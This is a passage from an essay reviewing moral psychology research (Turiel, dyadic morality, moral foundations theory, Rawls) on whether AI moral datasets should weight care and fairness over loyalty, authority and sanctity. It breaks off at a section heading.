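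More than 100 studies have found that preschoolers can make genuine moral judgements, according to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*. Three-year-olds think hitting is wrong even if teachers or parents permit it, and they give reasons such as "because it hurts". But they accept calling a teacher by their first name if the teacher agrees. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* describes research in which three-year-olds enforced moral rules on everyone but enforced conventions only on members of their own group.

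This suggests that a language model, since it talks to people from many groups, could hold everyone to the rules that even small children apply to everyone, and treat other rules as local custom. A shortage of rules about ritual in moral datasets would then matter no more than a shortage of rules about table manners. Clausen and colleagues draw a similar line in their survey, which leaves out etiquette because they don't equate impolite behaviour with immoral behaviour.

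The main objection is that some disgusting but harmless acts also pass Turiel's test. In 2002 the philosopher Shaun Nichols reported that children and adults judge a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it much as they judge a moral offender. They tend to think the spitting would be wrong even if the host allowed it. If the test defines morality, some harmless acts belong in the moral domain.

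Turiel replies that people who seem to disagree about morality often disagree about facts. The Brahmins whom Shweder interviewed condemned a son who eats chicken soon after his father's death. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) points out that these Brahmins believed eating the chicken stops the father's soul from reaching the afterlife. A secular Westerner who believed the same thing would probably object too. Turiel's reply is less convincing for the spitting guest, unless the other diners' discomfort counts as harm.

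Even where the reply works, it doesn't justify leaving such cases out. If the people concerned think eating the chicken harms the father, the case belongs in a dataset about harm. Abortion raises a similar problem. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* notes that some people consider it a private choice and others a moral transgression, so researchers can't assign it to one domain for everyone.

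*Representations of moral violations* reports three studies on this kind of variation. People's politics and how analytically they think partly predict how wrong, how universally wrong and how intrinsically harmful they find an act, and also which moral values they endorse. So Turiel's test identifies a core of violations that almost everyone agrees on, but people differ over which other acts pass it. Learning a rule early also doesn't make it more important, since a three-year-old can understand hitting but not treason.

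### Dyadic morality

Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein go further than Turiel, arguing that people condemn disloyalty and impurity because they see them as harmful. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2017), they argue that how strongly people condemn an act depends on whether it breaks a norm, how bad it makes them feel and how much harm they perceive. The theory is "dyadic" because harm involves a pair, an agent who acts intentionally and a victim who suffers. The harm only has to be perceived. For example, a patriot might see someone who burns a flag in private as hurting the nation.

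If they are right, a label such as loyalty or sanctity only describes the kind of harm. A dataset full of examples of harm would then cover what all moral judgements have in common, and would not be missing most of morality.

Schein and Gray tested part of this view in seven experiments published in 2015. In one, liberals and conservatives rated the immorality of acts that were harmful, unfair, disobedient, disloyal or impure. Few of the differences between the two groups across the experiments were statistically significant, and Schein and Gray concluded that both groups judge acts by comparing them with the same mental template of harm.

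Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto criticized the experiments in a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The samples had only 79 to 111 people each, and the "conservatives" included everyone who didn't identify as liberal, even moderates. With 95 people split evenly, a true gap of 0.4 standard deviations would reach significance only about half the time, and counting moderates as conservatives would probably shrink the gap.

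The political finding may still be right, since Blumenau and Lauderdale also found, in much larger samples, that left and right agree closely about concrete acts. But this doesn't show that harm is the reason for their judgements. Two people could condemn incest equally, one because of the risk to children and the other because it seems unclean.

Haidt, Graham and Ditto also distinguish two versions of the theory. In the strong version, all moral judgement comes down to harm, while in the weak one harm is only the most important of several concerns. They think the experiments support only the weak version, and note that fairness repeatedly emerged as a separate concern.

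Evidence from other researchers also counts against the strong version. *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts* reports three studies in which people judged defiling oneself to be worse than harming oneself, but defiling others to be about as bad as harming others. If defilement were just another kind of harm, it is unclear why it would seem worse than other harms only when people do it to themselves. Schein and Gray could answer that people see damage to the soul as worse than damage to the body, but counting more kinds of damage as harm makes the theory harder to test.

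In the same post, Haidt, Graham and Ditto agree that judgements of harm are more common than judgements based on other foundations, certainly in the West and perhaps in more traditional cultures too. They also acknowledge sometimes giving the impression that all the foundations matter equally in everyday life. This concession may help a defender of moral datasets more than dyadic morality does, because it comes from that theory's opponents and implies that a dataset of everyday judgements should contain more judgements about care than about sanctity.

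Gray and colleagues give a separate reason not to worry about the shortage of sanctity. They reviewed moral psychology papers on purity, their term for sanctity, and found about nine different meanings, ranging from respecting God to not eating gross things. Researchers have used the term for selling one's soul, keeping an untidy home and even deliberately wearing clothes that don't match. Gray and colleagues conclude that the only thing these acts share is that they don't obviously harm another person.

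Dataset makers' definitions of sanctity fit this criticism, because they range from public pools and dog mess to self-discipline and spirituality. There is no inherent reason to give a catch-all category a fifth of the labels. But the cases in it would still matter if the category were abolished, because people who are outraged by a torn holy book would be just as outraged if psychologists classified it as harm.

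Dyadic morality therefore supports changing how cases are labelled more than it supports the current selection of cases. In an interview with Deseret News (2025), Gray says people agree that protecting others from harm is important but disagree about what is harmful and who is vulnerable. A model would need to learn about those disagreements, and it can learn little about how a believer sees harm in a torn page from a dataset made up mostly of quarrels between flatmates and former partners.

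### Suspicion of the binding foundations

The political psychologist John Jost accepts that many people treat loyalty, obedience and purity as moral matters, but he thinks these people could be mistaken. In *An Interview with John Jost by Paul Rosenberg* (2015), he argues that people committed many of history's worst atrocities by faithfully applying these principles. He therefore thinks fairness and limiting harm should take priority.

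Jost's evidence concerns two traits. Authoritarianism is a readiness to submit to established authorities and punish people who defy them. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others. Studies in the United States and New Zealand found that people high in either trait tend to value the binding foundations more. In England and the Netherlands, people who saw the world as dangerous also valued these foundations more, but did not value care or fairness more.

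Matthew Kugler, Jost and a third researcher tested whether authoritarianism and social dominance explain the political differences in foundation scores. After they adjusted for both traits, the differences disappeared. Authoritarianism accounted for conservatives' higher scores on the binding foundations, and lower social dominance accounted for liberals' higher scores on care and fairness. Valuing the binding foundations was also correlated with hostility towards other groups and support for discrimination, while valuing care and fairness was correlated with less of both.

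One weakness is that the questionnaires overlap. Authoritarianism scales have long included an item on whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues for children to learn, and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire contains a very similar statement. If two scales measure nearly the same thing, adjusting for one will remove much of the difference in the other, whichever trait comes first. The results also can't show that the binding foundations cause discrimination. Jost calls the evidence so far "mainly circumstantial" and wants studies of actual behaviour.

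A defender could reply that circumstantial evidence justifies caution in a system that advises millions of people. That is reasonable, but caution doesn't require leaving these foundations out. To recognize when an appeal to loyalty is an excuse for covering up a crime, a model needs examples of both good and corrupt loyalty.

In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that disgust is a poor basis for law. An angry person can point to a wrong that someone has suffered, and others can assess the complaint, whereas disgust rests on ideas of contamination that often don't match any real danger. Majorities have directed it at Jews, women and gay people. Because it concerns disgust, the argument bears mainly on sanctity and doesn't apply to loyalty or authority. It is also about law rather than moral datasets, although a model that reproduced condemnations of people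 based on disgust could still do damage.

The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene offer a more general reason to discount some intuitions, known as a debunking argument. It has three steps:

1. A certain process, such as evolution, produced the intuition.
2. That process would have produced the intuition whether or not the act was really wrong.
3. Having the intuition is therefore little evidence that the act is wrong.

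Revulsion at sex between siblings is a standard example. It probably evolved because inbreeding harms children, but people still feel it when the siblings can't conceive.

The same argument threatens care and fairness. Moral foundations theorists trace all five foundations to evolution, and care and fairness can misfire too, as when people feel cheated by a vending machine. These intuitions may also be partial to some groups. In *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* (2019), two experiments with 958 people in total found that how strongly people endorse moral values depends partly on which group the question is about.

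The most famous intuition that Singer and Greene want to discount is about harm. Most people would divert a runaway trolley to save five people even if it killed one, but they think it's wrong to push a man off a footbridge to achieve the same result. In moral foundations theory, the reluctance to push would usually count as care. A dataset built on Singer and Greene's argument would give more weight to reasoning about consequences and less to many ordinary judgements about harm.

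Singer replies that at least one principle survives, namely that everyone's good matters equally. Evolution tends to favour partiality towards relatives and allies, so it is unlikely to have produced this principle. But this reply defends only impartial concern for welfare, and not the everyday care and fairness judgements that annotators write down.

A better reason to trust care and fairness intuitions more than the binding foundations may be that they are easier to correct. People can check a judgement about harm by finding out whether anyone suffered, and often a judgement about cheating by finding out who got what. It's hard to see a comparable check on whether an act was a desecration. This reason will persuade only people who already accept suffering and unequal treatment as the right things to check, and a devout person might check a judgement against scripture instead.

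### Common ground

The argument from common ground is that a system that has to serve everyone might rely on what everyone accepts, whichever intuitions are true. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) describes care and fairness as the most universal foundations, which most people endorse strongly. Religious people, conservatives and collectivist cultures tend to value the binding foundations more than other people do, but they can value care and fairness too.

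The philosopher John Rawls developed a similar idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and the good life, but they may still agree on basic principles of justice, each for their own reasons. A Catholic might support religious freedom because faith must be voluntary, and an atheist because the state should not interfere with belief. Rawls calls this an overlapping consensus. It is more stable than a truce because neither side would abandon it after gaining power.

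Applied to moral datasets, the argument could run as follows:

1. A widely used language model serves people who reasonably disagree about religion, family and nation.
2. It should guide them by principles they can accept from within their own outlooks.
3. Almost everyone accepts principles of care and fairness, while people differ much more about loyalty, authority and sanctity.
4. The datasets that teach it right and wrong should therefore lean on care and fairness.

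The second step is open to question. Rawls was concerned with laws and institutions that citizens can't easily escape, and he did not expect the consensus to cover the whole of morality. Someone who asks a chatbot how to arrange a father's funeral may want advice that fits the family's tradition, and nobody else has to follow that advice. The argument works better for a model's defaults, such as what it does when it knows nothing about the user, and for answers that affect other people.

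The third step is also weaker than it looks. Politically moderate Americans give sanctity some weight, though less than care, so the common ground may include some sanctity. More importantly, people who give fairness the same high score may mean different things by it.

Suppose three workers share a bonus of £900, having done 50%, 30% and 20% of the work. The third has a sick child and large medical bills. There are at least three ways to divide the money fairly:

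| Idea of fairness | First worker | Second worker | Third worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | £300 | £300 | £300 |
| Proportionality | £450 | £270 | £180 |
| Need | £200 | £200 | £500 |

The need row shows only one possible division. Jost describes equity, equality and need as distinct principles that can conflict. All three workers could rate fairness as extremely important in a survey and still disagree about how to divide the money. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire did not capture some of this disagreement until its 2023 revision separated equality from proportionality.

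Labels can also hide which kind of fairness people mean. Skórski and Landowska merged the Reddit corpus's separate labels for equality and proportionality into one fairness category so they could compare the corpus with tweets. That was sensible for their purpose, but a classifier trained on the merged labels learns to detect talk about fairness without distinguishing equality from proportionality.

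In Rawls's theory, an overlapping consensus requires people to agree on what justice demands, not just that it matters, so high fairness scores can't establish one. High care scores have the same limit, because people disagree about who counts as a victim. A defender of the view can reply that these disagreements arise mostly in hard cases. Almost everyone condemns stealing a colleague's wages or beating a child, whatever their theory of fairness or harm. The close agreement that Blumenau and Lauderdale found about concrete acts supports this reply. The common ground is therefore probably real, but it consists more of particular judgements than of whole foundations, and some of those judgements will be about loyalty or authority.

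### The reasons dataset builders give

The builders of ETHICS explain their choice of categories in more detail than most. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, give four reasons for covering justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality:

- Established ethical theories contain wisdom that people in several cultures have built up over centuries, and computer scientists shouldn't try to reinvent it.
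- Different people support different theories, so relying on one alone would be "simplistic and arbitrary".
- Each theory has practical limits that the others can help with.
- Theories can help settle conflicts between commonsense intuitions.

None of these is a reason to put care and fairness ahead of loyalty, authority and sanctity. The second is a reason to cover morality broadly, and Hendrycks and colleagues apply it to fairness itself, which they consider too narrow a basis for machine ethics. The dataset also distinguishes justice as treating similar cases alike from justice as giving people what they deserve. Its deontology section covers duties that come from requests and roles, such as a teacher's duty to give students feedback, so it may well contain material about authority.

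Their rules for selecting items come closer to the common-ground argument. They wanted clear-cut cases, avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed highly political or sexual Reddit posts. They had five workers label most of the short scenarios and kept each of those only if at least four agreed. They kept a Reddit post only if it had at least 100 votes, with 95% for the same verdict.

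Selecting for agreement can produce an emphasis on care that nobody intended. Suppose 95% of workers would say it is wrong to kick a dog, and 60% would say it is wrong to tear up a holy book. If a dataset keeps only scenarios on which at least four of five randomly chosen workers agree, 100 scenarios of each kind would yield about 98 condemned acts of cruelty and 34 condemned acts of desecration. With a more devout group of workers, the dataset would usually keep both kinds.

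Hendrycks and colleagues checked for cultural differences by having ten workers in India relabel each short commonsense scenario in the test set. The workers' majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. This agreement suggests that the moral judgments in the selected cases are widely shared, but it can't show which cases Indian workers would have written or kept.

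Other builders defend the emphasis on care and fairness even less. Ziems and colleagues present the Moral Integrity Corpus as representative of moral foundations theory, which does not imply that some foundations should come first. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset, uses the same five categories as ETHICS. It explains four of them with Western normative theories and includes commonsense morality without any particular theory. No builder of the main moral datasets appears to have defended the emphasis by appealing to Turiel, dyadic morality, debunking arguments or Rawls.

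Some of these defences wouldn't apply to every dataset. If binding intuitions are unreliable, that is a reason to leave them out of a dataset meant to teach what is right, but not out of one meant to predict what people think. Clausen and colleagues criticize ETHICS for blurring this difference. It is presented as applying normative theories, but online workers decide how to apply them, so in practice it records those workers' opinions.

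Hendrycks and colleagues write that the dataset would be better if it captured more value systems from more communities. They seem to regard its narrowness as a limitation rather than a principle they would defend.

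## The view that loyalty, authority and sanctity belong in the data

Psychologists have found that many people condemn acts that have no victim, and some philosophers argue that these people are sometimes right. A third argument is that a system used by people of many faiths and nations should know what its users consider wrong, whether or not they are right. Together these make a good case that models should learn to recognize disloyalty, disobedience and desecration as moral matters, but a weaker case that models should condemn whatever a patriot or a believer condemns.

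### What justice and welfare leave out

Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When Morality Opposes Justice*, argue that morality in most societies covers more than justice and welfare. The Old Testament, the Koran, the teachings of Confucius and almost any ethnography of a non-Western society contain detailed rules about loyalty, respect for elders, food, sex and menstruation. Kohlberg and Turiel collected data abroad, but Haidt and Graham say this research only measured how children of different ages performed by the standards of Kohlberg and Turiel's own theories and didn't ask what local people considered moral issues.

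Shweder's three ethics help explain why such rules seem moral to the people who hold them, because each ethic starts from a different idea of what a person is. In the ethic of autonomy, a person is an individual with preferences, and moral rules protect choice and prevent harm. In the ethic of community, a person holds a role in a family, tribe or institution that has its own standing and reputation. In the ethic of divinity, a person is a soul in a body, and the soul is a gift from God or a part of God, so people may not use their bodies however they like.

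Haidt and Graham match care and fairness to the ethic of autonomy, loyalty and authority to community, and sanctity to divinity. Under the ethic of autonomy, a man who lined a rabbit hutch with pages from his own holy book has wronged nobody, but under the ethic of divinity he has degraded something sacred, even though he was alone.

They also found that academic research has an imbalance like the one in moral datasets. Two readers rated the abstracts that the journal *Social Justice Research* published from 2002 to 2005. Fairness came up in 78% of the articles, care in 65%, authority in a third, and sanctity in only one article. Articles that discussed loyalty usually treated it as prejudice. This suggests that a dataset could have plenty of loyalty labels and still teach a model only that loyalty is a vice, which counting the labels would not reveal.

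Haidt and Graham consider societies built on all five foundations normal and modern liberalism an exception that needs explaining, though they don't count societies to support this. They tentatively suggest that mobility and diversity make it hard to base a morality on shared traditions, because people have to ask whose traditions to use. This is also an argument for leaving loyalty, authority and sanctity out of the data, since a chatbot's users are more diverse than the population of any city.

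### Harmless acts in Brazil and the United States

People who condemn a seemingly harmless act might just believe that it does harm. Haidt, Koller and Dias tested this in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993) with stories about private acts. A woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. A son promises his dying mother to visit her grave every week, but is then too busy to go. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In the other two stories, a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret, and a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it.

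The researchers interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife in the poor northeast and Porto Alegre in the wealthier south. In each city they chose 30 adults and 30 children from a richer social class and the same numbers from a poorer one. The richer adults were all university students. For each story, they asked whether the act hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the interviewee, whether anyone should stop or punish the actor, and whether it would be a bad custom in a country where people did it often.

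The table shows how the adults answered the last two questions, averaged over the five stories.

| Group | Would stop or punish the actor | Wrong in any country |
|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer adults | 63% | 70% |
| Recife, students | 35% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer adults | 57% | 64% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 34% | 29% |
| Philadelphia, poorer adults | 63% | 63% |
| Philadelphia, students | 19% | 14% |

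Social class made more difference than country. The students in Philadelphia answered more like students in Brazil than like poorer people near their campus.

Beliefs about harm don't explain the gap. Adults named a victim other than the actor in only 13% of cases. When Haidt and colleagues looked only at cases where people had said the act was harmless but would bother them, poorer adults in Philadelphia still said the act was wrong everywhere 60% of the time, compared with 10% for the students. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, whether people were bothered matched their verdict more often than whether they saw harm (70% against 56%). The reverse was true in the most permissive groups.

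A supporter of dyadic morality could reply that people sense harm they can't name. But some people seemed to look for a harm after they had already decided the act was wrong. One boy who condemned the woman with the flag suggested, hesitantly, that the flag might clog the drain.

The samples were small and uneven. In Philadelphia, the researchers stopped students on a campus walkway and poorer adults outside a McDonald's. All the richer participants there were White and all the poorer ones were Black, so class can't be separated from race in that city. But the class gap also appeared in Porto Alegre, where every participant was White. It appeared among the children too, whom the researchers found through schools in all three cities. In Philadelphia, poorer children called the acts wrong everywhere 72% of the time, compared with 25% for richer children.

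If the pattern still holds, annotators' education may matter as much as their politics. Many of the annotators whose backgrounds are known were students or had degrees. People with less schooling in the same cities might write more rules about harmless wrongs than conservatives with degrees would.

Even so, their rules might not raise the count for sanctity much. Only 12% of the adults' reasons mentioned disgust, sin or human dignity, and those reasons were most common for the chicken story. People often appealed to duty or respect instead, or just restated the rule, such as "it's wrong to eat your dog." An annotator reading that rule without the story might well label it care.

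### The revised questionnaire in 19 nations

The main study behind the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire is more recent and much broader. Atari and colleagues surveyed 3,902 people in 19 nations, about 205 in each, in samples balanced by age, gender and politics. The table gives average scores for five of the nations on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Nation | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
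|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
| Nigeria | 4.32 | 2.90 | 4.14 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 3.80 |
| Mexico | 3.77 | 2.87 | 3.80 | 3.78 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Ireland | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 |

Care scored higher than authority in 16 of the 19 nations, which supports the idea that care is widely shared. But loyalty and authority both scored higher than equality, one kind of fairness, in every nation. The wording probably explains part of this result, because several of the equality statements say that everyone should have the same income, while one of the authority statements says only that we all need to learn from our elders. Still, a dataset builder can't assume that everyone ranks every kind of fairness above loyalty.

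Scores on all the foundations tended to be higher in nations culturally further from the United States, but the link was strongest for sanctity (a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.25 for loyalty and 0.15 to 0.18 for the rest). Sanctity scores also differed widely by religion, with Muslims averaging 3.94, Christians 3.21 and people without a religion 2.45.

Atari and colleagues also checked which foundation's scores were most closely tied, positively or negatively, to scores on the others. It was authority in 14 of the 19 nations. This makes authority an odd concern to treat as marginal, though it doesn't mean that people in those nations think about authority more than anything else.

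The sanctity averages are the least reliable. People in different countries seem to have understood some of the statements differently, especially one about treating the body as a temple. By the researchers' test, only the sanctity foundation had too many such differences for a safe comparison between countries.

Another limitation, quoted in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), is that the survey reached only people educated enough to complete it online. Given the class differences in Brazil and Philadelphia, the survey may understate how much the binding foundations matter to people with less education.

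### Arguments that don't depend on surveys

Philosophers can defend loyalty, authority and sanctity without asking how many people believe in them. For example, they can compare two acts that do equal harm and ask whether one still seems worse. Haidt, in *The New Synthesis in Moral Psychology* (2007), suggests several such pairs, including slapping a friend and slapping your father, both with permission and in the same comedy sketch. Someone who hesitates more over the father can then ask whether there is a good reason to, though the hesitation alone doesn't prove that there is.

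The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers such a reason for loyalty in the essay "Relationships and Responsibilities" (1997). Suppose a woman has one free hour at the care home where her father lives. A stranger there, who never has visitors, would enjoy her company slightly more than her father would. If only welfare counts, she should visit the stranger. Scheffler argues that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means seeing the other person's needs as making special claims on you. If the woman has good reason to value her relationship with her father, she owes him something she doesn't owe the stranger.

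One objection is that she never chose her father, so it's unclear how she came to owe him anything. Another is that special duties favour people who already have families and give the stranger nothing. Scheffler takes both objections seriously but doesn't think they eliminate special duties. The account also limits these duties, because people have no good reason to value some relationships. A gang member can't so easily appeal to it to justify refusing to inform on a murderer.

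The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argues that an authority is legitimate when following its orders helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than judging for themselves would. Its orders then replace their own judgement on the matter. For example, a harbour master with radar might order a skipper to wait outside the harbour in fog. On Raz's view, a skipper who thinks the channel is clear and sails in anyway is wrong to do so, even if the channel is clear and the ship arrives safely.

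Robert Paul Wolff, in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), objects that people have a duty to decide for themselves and can never treat an order as binding just because someone gave it. Raz can answthat deciding whose judgement to rely on is also a use of one's own reason. Another criticism is that the harbour master's authority comes entirely from preventing collisions, so the case is about care rather than authority. That may be true, but such a case would still teach a model that people sometimes have to obey when they see no danger, which ordinary cases of harm don't teach. Raz's test also limits the harbour master's authority, since having radar doesn't justify giving the skipper orders about personal matters such as marriage.

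Sanctity is harder to defend, but some cases for it don't depend on religion. Suppose medical students use a donated body as a puppet for a joke, and the dead man has no relatives who could find out. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Haidt and colleagues discuss, thought mistreating a corpse was harmless in the narrow sense that it damages no interest except people's interest in not being offended. He also thought the law shouldn't ban acts merely for being sinful. But an act can be wrong even if it should be legal, and most people would probably think worse of the students. Immanuel Kant extended this kind of respect to one's own living body, arguing in 1797 that it's wrong to sell a tooth to be implanted in someone else's mouth.

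In a 1973 thought experiment about nature, Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth destroying every living thing he can. No human is left to suffer from this, but animals could, so a clearer case is a last survivor who cuts down an ancient tree for fun. Philosophers such as Singer, who think that only beings capable of suffering or enjoyment have interests, would say that the survivor does nothing wrong to the tree, though others think it deserved better treatment.

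These arguments support particular judgements more than they support whole moral foundations. Scheffler gives no reason to put country before conscience, and Raz gives no reason to obey an incompetent official. But if even a few of the arguments succeed, a dataset without loyalty, authority and sanctity leaves out some things that really are wrong.

### What a widely used system owes its users

Someone cooking for a widowed mother-in-law from a traditional household in Bhubaneswar might ask a chatbot for a good fish recipe. According to Shweder's research, as described by Haidt and colleagues, people there believed that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. A model that treated food only as a matter of taste and health would suggest a curry, and the cook might badly insult the mother-in-law without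 knowing why.

The argument from legitimacy starts with users in places like Bhubaneswar, Lagos and Dublin, who rely on AI systems but had no say in their moral training. A system that treats some users' most serious prohibitions as quirks serves them badly and also favors one side in a dispute about what morality covers. Users can more readily accept a system that at least recognizes what they consider wrong.

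Haidt and Graham similarly ask psychologists to recognize loyalty, authority and sanctity as moral concerns "even if they are not your moral concerns". They add that they aren't asking journals to praise favouritism or inequalities of power.

This argument is compatible with the argument from common ground, because a system could use widely shared principles by default and still understand less widely shared ones well enough to notice when they matter.

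Such knowledge may not have to come from a moral dataset, since the ordinary text used to train language models already describes mourning customs and dietary laws. Yu and colleagues found that models distinguish the five foundations, at least roughly, before any training to follow instructions. They also note that training mostly on English text can skew models towards Western values. But a model can learn that a custom exists without learning to treat it as relevant to what someone should do. A moral dataset teaches that relevance, so a narrow one could train a model to disregard customs it has already learned about.

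A more serious worry is that communities contain dissenters. The mother-in-law may love fish and resent the rule. If the chatbot assumes that she shares her neighbours' beliefs, it helps them enforce the rule against her. The system therefore needs to learn that many people accept the rule and that she may not be one of them.

### The gap between belief and rightness

None of the survey evidence shows that it is wrong for a widow to eat fish. Large majorities have been mistaken about slavery and the status of women, and a dataset that turned every common belief into a rule would preserve such mistakes.

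The system Delphi shows how easily a description of people's moral views turns into a moral judgement. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) say in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that they trained it on descriptive judgements, meaning those people actually make, but it gives users plain verdicts. Talat and colleagues (2021) object in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a system trained by averaging individual judgements can only approximate the morality of the people it learned from.

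A model that learned the average answer about the flag would describe none of the six groups in the 1993 study well. Of all the adults in the study, 35% said that cleaning a bathroom with a flag is wrong in any country, but the figure was 3% among students in Philadelphia and 67% among poorer adults in Porto Alegre. No group came within ten points of 35%.

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a study of Delphi's moral philosophy, reports the related criticism that some researchers try to train ethical language models without stating which values they are teaching, and end up mixing several that conflict. Adding thousands of rules about ritual and rank without recording whose rules they are would make this problem worse.

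LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, take the objection further. One of their examples is the Moral Machine, an online game that asks people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A car that matches the players' answers matches the opinions of a particular group of people, but it doesn't necessarily do the right thing, because what people want doesn't by itself settle what anyone ought to do.

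LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that a true ethics benchmark is impossible, because a benchmark needs correct answers and philosophers disagree about whether ethics has any. They suggest talking about values instead, and always asking whose values they are. A company can test whether its model refuses to help torturers without settling that debate, but it is then testing for a value it has chosen, which is close to what LaCroix and Luccioni recommend.

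The objection that annotators' opinions can't make an act wrong applies to every foundation, so it covers kicking a dog as much as tearing up a holy book. Anyone who wants to keep the judgment against kicking the dog but drop the one against tearing up the book needs a further argument, such as Singer's about impartial concern for welfare. Anyone who wants a model to condemn both acts also needs more than a survey to justify it.

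### Recognizing, representing and endorsing

Much of the disagreement about binding cases comes from treating three aims as one. A dataset can teach a model to recognize that an act raises a certain moral concern, to represent accurately what different groups think of the act, or to endorse a verdict on it. The torn holy book could appear in a dataset in any of these ways (the numbers are invented):

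| Aim | What the item would say | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the foundation | Many believers consider this a desecration, even if nobody sees it. | Evidence that people moralize such acts |
| Representing its adherents | Of 100 devout readers, 80 called it wrong, as did 15 of 100 secular readers. | A fair sample of each group |
| Endorsing its verdict | It is wrong to tear up a holy book. | A moral argument |

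The psychological evidence supports recognizing all five foundations. The argument from legitimacy also supports representing the people who hold them, including those who dissent from their own community. Only the philosophical arguments support endorsing a moral verdict, and they must be made separately for each act.

Rules of thumb fit this scheme awkwardly because they are worded like endorsements. The estimates of agreement in Social-Chem-101 are a step towards representing opinion, but they don't show which people would agree. A builder who added "A widow should not eat fish" in the same format would teach the model to endorse the rule, even if the aim was only to teach it that the rule exists.

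Recognizing a concern isn't always enough. Few people would want a model to say only that many cultures object to kicking dogs. The same goes for some binding cases, such as the soldier who deserts and leaves the wounded behind. Recognition is probably enough in the fish case, where the chatbot could mention that some traditional families would see the dish as a wrong against the dead husband, and suggest asking the mother-in-law what she'd like to eat.

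## What share each foundation should have

Anyone who says a dataset contains too much care and fairness assumes that a smaller amount would be right. At least four standards could set that amount: how often each foundation comes up in daily life, how much weight the public gives it, an equal share for each, or enough cases of each to test a model reliably. The choice matters most for sanctity, which would get about 6% of the items if shares matched daily life and 20% if they were equal.

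### Frequency in daily life

For *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues prompted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their smartphones five times a day for three days. Participants said whether they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour, and described any such act in their own words. Of the 13,240 responses, 28.9% described one.

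The researchers sorted these events into the five original foundations and liberty, but needed two more categories, honesty and self-discipline, to cover what people had written. The last column below leaves out liberty, honesty and self-discipline and rescales the rest.

| Category | Share of all moral events | Share among the five foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 50.6% | 63% |
| Fairness | 13.9% | 17% |
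| Honesty | 12.8% | – |
| Authority | 5.6% | 7% |
| Sanctity | 5.2% | 6% |
| Loyalty | 4.8% | 6% |
| Self-discipline | 3.8% | – |
| Liberty | 3.3% | – |

So care dominates daily life, at least as these North Americans reported it. By this standard, some of the labelled corpora have too little care. It makes up 47% of the labels on r/AmItheAsshole and 25% of those on tweets, both well below the 63% in the daily-life reports. Sanctity makes up 5% of the Reddit labels, about the same as its share in those reports.

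The study may overstate care for this purpose. Care was especially common among good deeds, such as helping someone, so a dataset that is mostly about wrongdoing should contain less of it. The study also put each event in only one category, which hides secondary concerns. People reported only what struck them as moral. Scientific American's *Smartphone App Takes Morality Science Out of the Lab* gives prayer as an example of the sanctity events, but someone who prays or keeps a food rule every day may not think of it as an event. The same study in Bhubaneswar could well find a much higher share of sanctity events.

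Honesty is arguably the biggest gap the study found in the five foundations, since it came up more than twice as often as sanctity. In *Some good news about everyday moral life*, Koleva welcomed the finding that about 80% of events fit the foundations, and said that she and her colleagues had been discussing adding honesty, liberty and self-discipline for over a year. Leaving honesty out distorts the other counts. If Hofmann and colleagues had put all their honesty events under loyalty, as the Moral Integrity Corpus does with lying, loyalty would have risen from 4.8% to 17.6% and overtaken fairness.

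Moral language is much rarer in everyday talk than people's own estimates might suggest. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) asked 581 people how much of their conversation touched on morality, and the average answer was 21.5%. They then analysed recordings from 542 other Americans, who had carried a device that captured short snippets of sound through the day. Annotators found moral content in only 4.7% of the 50,961 transcribed snippets. A classifier found it in 2.2% of 111,886 Facebook posts.

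Care was again the most common foundation in the recordings, but sanctity came ahead of fairness. The researchers attribute this mainly to one group that they recorded before and after a meditation course. Broad definitions may also have contributed, since one of their examples of sanctity is saying "Ew" at something disgusting. On Facebook, fairness made up 47.5% of the moral content and care 31.4%. The individualizing foundations, care and fairness, therefore dominate most of these records.

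The main objection to using frequency as a standard is that rare cases can matter a great deal. Few people have to decide whether to report a brother to the police, but someone who asks a chatbot about it probably needs a good answer more than someone who asks whether to lend a neighbour a ladder.

### Weight given by the public

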